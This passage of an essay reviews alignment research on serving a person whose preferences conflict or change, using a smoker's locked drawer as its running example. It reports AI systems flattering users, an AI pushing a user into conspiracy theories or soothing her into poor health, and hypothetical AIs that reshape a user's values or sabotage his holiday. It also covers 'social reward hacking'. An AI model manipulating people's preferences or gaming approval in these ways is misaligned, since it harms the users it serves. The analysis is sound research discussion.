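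Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests why the gap arises. Quick emotional reactions are frequent and similar from person to person, so they are easier to predict than considered judgements, and a system trained to predict behaviour will learn mostly from them. It then shows people more of what provokes these reactions, and their responses become its next set of data. If that is right, a user's history partly reflects what the system showed her. Lerman recommends asking people about their longer-term values as well as recording their clicks. She argues for her explanation but doesn't test it experimentally. Her recommendation doesn't depend on the division into two systems, which is no more secure here than it was in psychology.

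### Goals and momentary wishes in conversation

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can ask people what they want, and people often tell it unprompted. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested what happens when someone's immediate preference conflicts with a long-term goal. They used a language model to write 250 scenarios, such as a person who wants to get fit without injury but prefers extreme workouts. Over ten rounds, one copy of a model then argued for the goal while another, playing the user, argued for the preference.

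The first copy became increasingly likely to side with the preference as the rounds went on. Giving it a profile of the user made no significant difference, but it yielded more often when the simulated user argued from personal experience. A single model, Qwen3 235B, played both parts and another AI judged the results, so real conversations may go differently.

The test also stipulates that the goal is what the user really wants. Outside the test, someone who asks for the same thing ten times and explains why it matters to her has given some evidence that she wants it. An assistant that defended the original goal in every round would have served Arpaly's Emily badly, because she was miserable in her chemistry doctorate. An assistant is wrong to give way only if the user's argument contains nothing that should change its view of what is good for her.

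When a user's behaviour doesn't make her preference clear, an assistant may act on a tendency of its own. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models choices such as 20 cents in one week or 20 cents in four weeks, with the amounts varying. They told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted strongly in the instructed direction. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future, and some models gave the same answer whatever the instructions. These models are no longer current, and the sums were small and hypothetical. The study also measured what the models chose for themselves or in a role, which might differ from what they would advise a user to do. Still, the results are a reason to check that an assistant can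 represent a user's patience before relying on it to plan for her.

### Approval and flattery

Developers also train chatbots on people's approval of their answers, which is another momentary reaction. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse almost anything they said. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery.

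Later experiments suggest why ratings alone don't correct the problem. Myra Cheng and her colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

Knowing more about a user can increase some kinds of flattery and reduce others. When Kelley and Riedl gave nine models a profile of the person asking for advice, the answers became more soothing, but most models also became more likely to question how the person had framed the problem. But in debates, the profiles made most models more open to the user's view when the user disagreed.

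A user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may be divided between a self that wants praise and one that wants the truth. But she may also simply believe that the answer is honest. If so, she has only one preference, for an honest opinion, and is mistaken about which answer satisfies it. Evans and colleagues built their program to allow for both temptation and false beliefs, and a developer interpreting a thumbs-up has to do the same. The developer could test which explanation is right by showing the user that the chatbot praises everyone's work in the same terms, and then asking whether she still likes the answer.

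## Whether an AI must choose among a person's selves

Suppose the smoker's friend is away. At breakfast the smoker puts her cigarettes in a drawer with an electronic lock and tells an AI assistant to keep it shut that evening, whatever she says. At nine she tells the assistant to open it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a very similar case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food.

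The assistant has the same two options as the friend but may have more influence. It may talk to the smoker all day, and its developers may have trained it on whatever earns her approval. It might therefore avoid the difficulty by changing what she wants.

### The case for choosing first

The argument that an AI must choose among a person's selves before it can help her has four premises.

1. A human being contains several preference-holders.
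2. Their preferences conflict.
3. Whatever a helper does, even if it does nothing, favours some of them over others.
4. No verdict of the whole person settles the conflict.

If all four are true, the AI or its designers must decide whose preferences count before it can do "what she wants".

The claim that a human contains several preference-holders is the weakest of these. Apart perhaps from alters, none of the supposed selves does well on the three tests. Some alignment researchers still call a person's conflicting wants subagents, while others reply that this is only one description among many. An engineer can model a thermostat in several ways, and reconciling the models might look like bargaining, though nothing in the thermostat bargains. Someone deciding whether to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, wants to save lives and also wants not to kill, but she doesn't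 settle the conflict as two bargainers might, by agreeing to pull the lever half the time. On this view, a good model of a person would contain thousands of overlapping patterns, and only a few would resemble agents.

That seems right, but the argument doesn't need subagents. Even if one woman makes both requests, the drawer still has to be open or shut at nine. But an assistant that chooses wrongly is then mistaken about what is good for her, not unfair to a subagent.

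Some conflicts disappear when the person learns the facts. If Alice wants fast food because she wrongly believes she has recovered, the assistant can tell her so. In other cases, it can ask what she wants or keep her options open. The smoker, however, has already answered twice, and at breakfast she asked to have one option fewer. The assistant could offer to open the drawer after twenty minutes, but this still gives some weight to each request. It matters more that one cigarette does little harm, so a mistake tonight would not be serious, whereas a mistake by the sailors holding down Ahab could have been.

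One objection to the last premise is that a person's verdict is whatever she reaches through her own process of deciding. If the smoker remembers her promise at nine, weighs it and still wants the drawer open, she has decided. This is a good objection when someone has simply reconsidered. But the smoker also made a decision about exactly this situation at breakfast, and an assistant that influences how she decides can't treat the outcome as independent evidence of what she wants.

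### Parts, a world model and a rule

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, put the difficulty in terms of alignment, the relation that an AI should have to the person it serves. They ask whether a human has that relation to herself, and think that on most definitions she either doesn't or it is unclear. Their toy model of a person has three components:

- parts p₁, …, pₙ with different goals, only some of which are worth treating as agents
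- a model of the world that all the parts share
- an aggregation rule, Σ, that turns what the parts want into action, given that model

"What she wants" could then mean the output of Σ, what the individual parts want, or the output of a better rule. The better rule would be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no part could get more of what it wants without another getting less. At nine o'clock, the output of the smoker's Σ is a demand for the key. Her parts want a cigarette, healthy lungs and a kept promise. A better rule might produce a request for a nicotine patch.

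An AI that serves the output of Σ will neglect whatever Σ neglects. It may also learn how the parts and the rule work, and raise her approval by changing them. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine a user who asks for help becoming more productive at work. The AI works out that he would spend more time on work if he stopped caring about friends, family, sports and art, so it makes him stop caring about them.

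An AI that serves the parts of a person may override that person's own way of deciding. For example, a user asks for a nice holiday destination for himself and his partner. The AI simulates years of his inner dialogue and concludes that he stays in the relationship only because he is afraid of living alone. It books somewhere horrible so that the couple will quarrel and break up.

The productivity example may show only that the AI took an instruction too literally, since any competent secretary would know that the user didn't want to lose his friends. The holiday example is more troubling because the AI could be right about him. Even so, it could have told him what it thought instead of arranging a miserable week.

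A developer might instead train a model to represent the whole person, including the parts, the rule and the view of the world, and then give everything more computing power. Kulveit and Hadshar object that the parts may not grow in proportion. A smoker's craving for a cigarette is simpler to represent than her hopes for her children, so the craving could gain influence merely because it is easier to compute. They have a similar worry about a theorem by the computer scientist Andrew Critch, who showed that when parties with different beliefs share a machine, a Pareto-optimal policy tends over time to favour whoever best predicts the machine's inputs. A part could then lose influence because it is badly informed, even though its wishes matter just as much.

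They also reject the hope that a more capable AI will solve the problem later, because existing systems already have to deal with divided users.

### When many agents count as one

In the longer term, Kulveit hopes for a theory of hierarchical agency, a mathematical account of agents made up of other agents, as a company is made up of departments. He would like it to do for these systems what game theory did for conflict and cooperation, and to make it possible to define, for example, what it would mean for a person to treat her own parts kindly.

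One reply is that the problem might disappear if such a theory specified when a group of agents counts as a single agent. Humans might qualify, and developers could then stop worrying about their parts. In a toy version of the theory, a system has an intention if some combination of beliefs and goals would make its action uniquely best. Two people playing matching pennies, in which one wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ, may each have good reason to play at random. But no common goal makes random play by both of them uniquely best, so the pair has no collective intention.

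The smoker would pass this test too easily, because her behaviour is also consistent with her being perfectly rational and liking both halves of her routine. An assistant that accepted this explanation would open the drawer, because it would be assuming that she never regrets anything and so has no conflict.

### What she would want on reflection

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. For a single person, the AI would act on the wishes she would have after ideal reflection. Kulveit and Hadshar think the proposal addresses the right problem, but that nobody has turned it into something a developer could train a system to do.

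The smoker already knows the medical facts, so more information wouldn't change much. Longer reflection would probably favour keeping the drawer shut, though the woman of ninety might reflect just as long and light a cigarette. The same person might also conclude either that an AI should follow her explicit reasoning or that it should follow her heart, depending on the series of questions she was asked as she reflected. Either conclusion could be stable, because she would then approve of the method that had produced it. Adding her preferences about her preferences therefore doesn't guarantee a single answer.

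An assistant could try to work out a person's reflective wishes without changing her, but it would then be acting on a decision she hasn't made. If it led her through the reflection instead, its choice of questions might determine the result.

### When the AI can change the judge

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores everything the AI does. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the score depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best according to every state of mind she could come to have.

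Their example is Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories. The first time the AI exposes him to one, he scores it at −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up the scores he gives at the time, the total is positive by the third exposure. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that in simple cases with two states of mind, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if the person's long-run average score would be higher afterward.

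They compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. The table applies them to the smoker on a single evening, on the assumption, in every column but the last, that the assistant doesn't affect her state of mind.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Drawer at nine | Could it reward changing her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each moment | Open | Yes |
| Final | Hers at the end | Open if she judges that night, shut if she judges next morning | Yes, very freely |
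| Initial | Hers at breakfast | Shut | Yes, in some cases |
| Natural shifts | Hers at each moment, as it would have been without the AI | Open | Yes, in some cases |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, if her mind develops as it would have without the AI | Open, if that doesn't affect her later preferences | No |
| Myopic | Hers at that moment, ignoring the future | Open | Yes, in some cases |
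| Privileged | The one the designer thinks correct | Depends on the designer | Yes, in some cases |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have | Depends on what counts as doing nothing | Only if all of them approve |

Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged objective. They liken the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to the final objective, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. In a continuation of Alice's story, her assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, though the Alice who made the first request would have been horrified.

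An assistant loyal to the breakfast request could still have a reason to change the smoker. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would draw him back in whenever he lost interest. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him to become one, and he will then hate it. Shortening the AI's planning horizon rules out slow manipulation, but a system that plans only as far as the next click will choose clickbait, which gradually destroys the user's trust.

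ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows an action only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would judge it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. From the allowed actions, it then picks one that can't be improved by the standards of one state of mind without becoming worse by those of another. For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies. With the smoker, it isn't clear what doing nothing means. If it means leaving the lock alone, the drawer stays shut and her breakfast request is honored by default. If it means that she never had an assistant, she smokes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline can be hard to define, and in this case the choice of baseline largely determines the outcome.

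They don't think any of the eight objectives is right in general, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. That is somewhat reassuring about the drawer, but less so about influence, because an AI can be trained with millions of rewards for whatever pleases people, and a friend is not.

### The standards of a good assistant

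Carroll also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which argues that an AI should aim to meet the standards of its role, as a good doctor or accountant does, instead of treating preferences as the target. The paper suggests that existing training often works this way already, because raters judge whether an answer is truthful or harmless and don't simply report what they would like for themselves. It also objects to adding up the preferences of a person's time-slices, arguing that this ignores the practical unity that Korsgaard thought made someone one person.

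On their account, a good assistant admits it is unsure what the user wants. It leaves hard choices to her but helps her make them well. It understands that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also takes other people into account.

These standards conflict at nine o'clock. The smoker's concern for her health favours keeping the drawer shut, while respect for her autonomy arguably favours opening it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the details for society to negotiate. People could agree, for instance, that an assistant may hold a lock for one night at a user's request, but must open it after half an hour if she insists. The smoker would know these terms at breakfast. The assistant could then follow them without deciding which request expressed her real self, though the people who wrote the rule would still have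 had to decide how far a person may bind herself.

The ban on manipulation rules out soothing her into smoking or frightening her into quitting, but it gives less guidance about gentler influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes in someone's values from illegitimate ones, particularly when the person's preferences have adapted to an addictive environment.

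### Talking it through

An assistant could also help the smoker work out her own view. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this for people's opinions about how an AI should behave. A user comments on a varied set of examples. A language model guesses which features matter to her and suggests others she may have overlooked, and she replies. The system then asks about the example it is least sure of. A language model uses the whole conversation to judge new cases on her behalf.

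They tested it with 30 people. Twenty-one explained what they considered respectful behaviour by a simulated apple picker among other people's orchards, and nine considered whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The system predicted their judgements 9 to 12 percent more accurately than a version without the reflective conversation. But the participants judged the test cases right after that conversation, so the result doesn't show that their views would have lasted even a few hours.

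For the smoker, the result might depend on the hour, as her answer might if her friend asked her to choose a rule. The conversation could also change her mind, because the system suggests considerations to her and because explaining an opinion can strengthen it, as the choice-blindness experiments showed. The assistant would be more useful if it held the conversation at both times and showed her both records.

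In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge an AI partly by how it affects a user's psychology and relationships over time. They describe three dilemmas within a person: whether to serve her immediate wishes or her long-term good, how her choices can remain her own when the AI helps to shape them, and how to value AI companionship without crowding out other people. They also warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues such as flattery to change what the user wants and so earn a better score.

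Kirk and colleagues lean towards the long-term self, but don't say how much present well-being to trade for future well-being. They suggest that assistants could add some friction or offer evidence and sound arguments, if the user wants this. The smoker wanted this help at breakfast but no longer wants it at nine. She might also leave the drawer shut because she has grown fond of the assistant and hates to disappoint it, which would be good for her lungs but would make the decision less her own.

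### Layers of preference

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI will influence what people want and try to set limits on how it does so. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The smoker's craving belongs to the first layer, but the layers don't clearly separate her two requests, since either could fit how she sees herself.

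In their proposal, an AI tries to improve the person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- It mustn't cause too much conflict between the layers.
- She mustn't be too dissatisfied with the outcome when she looks back at the end.
- It mustn't shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- It mustn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should preserve her ability to shape her own future.

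This is more useful than ParetoUD, which Kanwal and Tran criticise because it would often recommend inaction. But an assistant could satisfy the first two constraints by changing her. The conflict between her layers would shrink if her craving faded, but also if she stopped caring about her health. In either case she might look back contentedly. The requirement of accurate beliefs stops the assistant from telling her that smoking is safe, but not from encouraging her to mind the danger less. Only the limit on shifting her preferences clearly rules that out.

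Kanwal and Tran admit that this limit doesn't suit every case. If the baseline is what would have happened without the AI, the limit protects whatever the person was already becoming, including an addict. They note that public health workers treat preferences for smoking as legitimate targets of intervention, and say intervention may sometimes be needed to preserve a person's agency. So before the smoker uses the lock, the developers have to decide whether her wish for a cigarette is an addiction the assistant may try to weaken or a preference it should leave alone.
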